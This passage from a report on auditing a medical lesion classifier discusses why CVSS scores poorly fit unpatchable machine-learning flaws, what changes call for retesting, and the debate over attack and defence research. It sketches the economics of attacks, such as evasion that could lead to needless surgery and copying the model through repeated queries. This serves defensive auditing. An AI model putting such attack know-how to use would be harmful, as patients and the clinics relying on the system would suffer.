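The four multipliers in the first line mean that the attacker works over a network, faces no unusual obstacles, needs an ordinary account, and needs no action from anyone else. The 0.56 stands for serious damage to the integrity of the answers. The total is 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5 under the rules, or "medium".

This formula does not include the attack success rate. The score would be 6.5 whether the attack worked on 2% or 75% of photographs, so it would not change if the company cut the rate from 32% to 11%. The score also depends on a debatable judgment about whether the attack harms a separate system, such as the insurer's. If the auditor decides that it does, the score rises to 7.7, or "high".

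*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) scored a general weakness of machine-learning classifiers with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and got the maximum of 10.0, which it considered unreasonable. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) adds that CVSS doesn't reflect well how a vulnerability worsens a model's decisions, and can't keep up with models that change as they learn.

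The lack of a patch makes these problems worse. A software company can use scores to decide which flaws to fix first, and a fix normally removes the flaw once customers install it. The lesion company can only make the attack less successful or less profitable, so it needs a rating that falls with the success rate. Researchers also usually keep a software flaw secret until a patch is ready, but *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* questions whether this practice can work for flaws that nobody can patch. The audit contract should therefore set a publication date that doesn't depend on a fix.

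Several organisations have developed alternatives. Microsoft (2023) announced three categories of flaw specific to AI, including "inference manipulation", which covers attacks that change a model's answers without changing the model. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) presented a scoring system for AI agents in March 2026. OWASP intends the scores to help organisations decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it.

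For the lesion classifier, a short written reason is more useful than a decimal score. The finding deserves a severity rating of "high" because patients could have needless surgery, a clinic could profit after about 105 photographs, and the attack needs only a normal account. If insurers started checking biopsy reports before paying, the severity would fall even if the classifier stayed the same.

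### When to test again

The hash in the report tells a hospital that something has changed, but not which results are out of date.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, including any fine-tuning | Every test of the model, and every proof |
| A new output, such as a heat map or an extra decimal place | Copying, privacy and black-box evasion tests |
| New image-processing code or number format | Evasion tests and proofs, plus a comparison on the control set |
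| A stronger public attack | The tests it could improve, starting with results of "not broken" |
| A lower price per photograph | Every test whose budget depends on the price |

Even a short round of fine-tuning on photographs from one new hospital requires a full retest. The fine-tuning may barely change the average accuracy, yet expose the new patients more than the old ones, because the network was trained on the new photographs last.

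A price cut is easy to overlook because the system stays the same. If the company cut its fee from €0.50 to €0.10 per query, a competitor with €10,000 could send 100,000 queries instead of 20,000. The company should also schedule a retest after a fixed period, such as a year, because it may not notice when a researcher publishes a better attack.

### What deserves attention first

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the field rewards attacks more than defences. Zhang classified the papers cited by 16 reviews and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 at security conferences and journals but 1.12 at AI ones. He suggests that an attack paper needs just one convincing success, while reviewers expect a defence to work against many attacks without making the model much worse.

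The ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on the choice of reviews. It was about 1.4 before Zhang removed duplicates. Leaving out one review of black-box attacks, which cited 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, lowers it to 1.1. Leaving out a review of certified robustness instead raises it to 1.9. The number of papers is also a poor measure of their value. Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 of the defences they examined, so for several years researchers needed better attacks to find out which defences worked.

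Zhang's argument is stronger on practical protection. He accepts that attack research is essential and that many proposed defences fail because they are hard to build into real products. An audit can help by testing the company's whole service, including account monitoring and the insurer's checks, which most research papers leave out.

Researchers also disagree about how much privacy attacks matter. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) concludes that these attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that relying on them can push companies into defences that needlessly reduce accuracy. That is a good reason not to add heavy noise to a cancer classifier because of one alarming AUC, but there is less reason to skip the test, since running it doesn't affect accuracy and may find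 a few patients at much greater risk than the average.

There is little public evidence of what organisations test. In 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* reported that organisations had no way to scan their systems for known machine-learning flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that such flaws often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. Published audits and system cards show that some companies review code and test prompt attacks, but these documents cover only companies that chose to publish.

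The lesion company should start by securing access to the model file and the hospital records, because stolen weights would help with all three attacks. It should then look for linked accounts, because a clinic that can't collect 20,000 answers will have a much worse copy of the model to attack.
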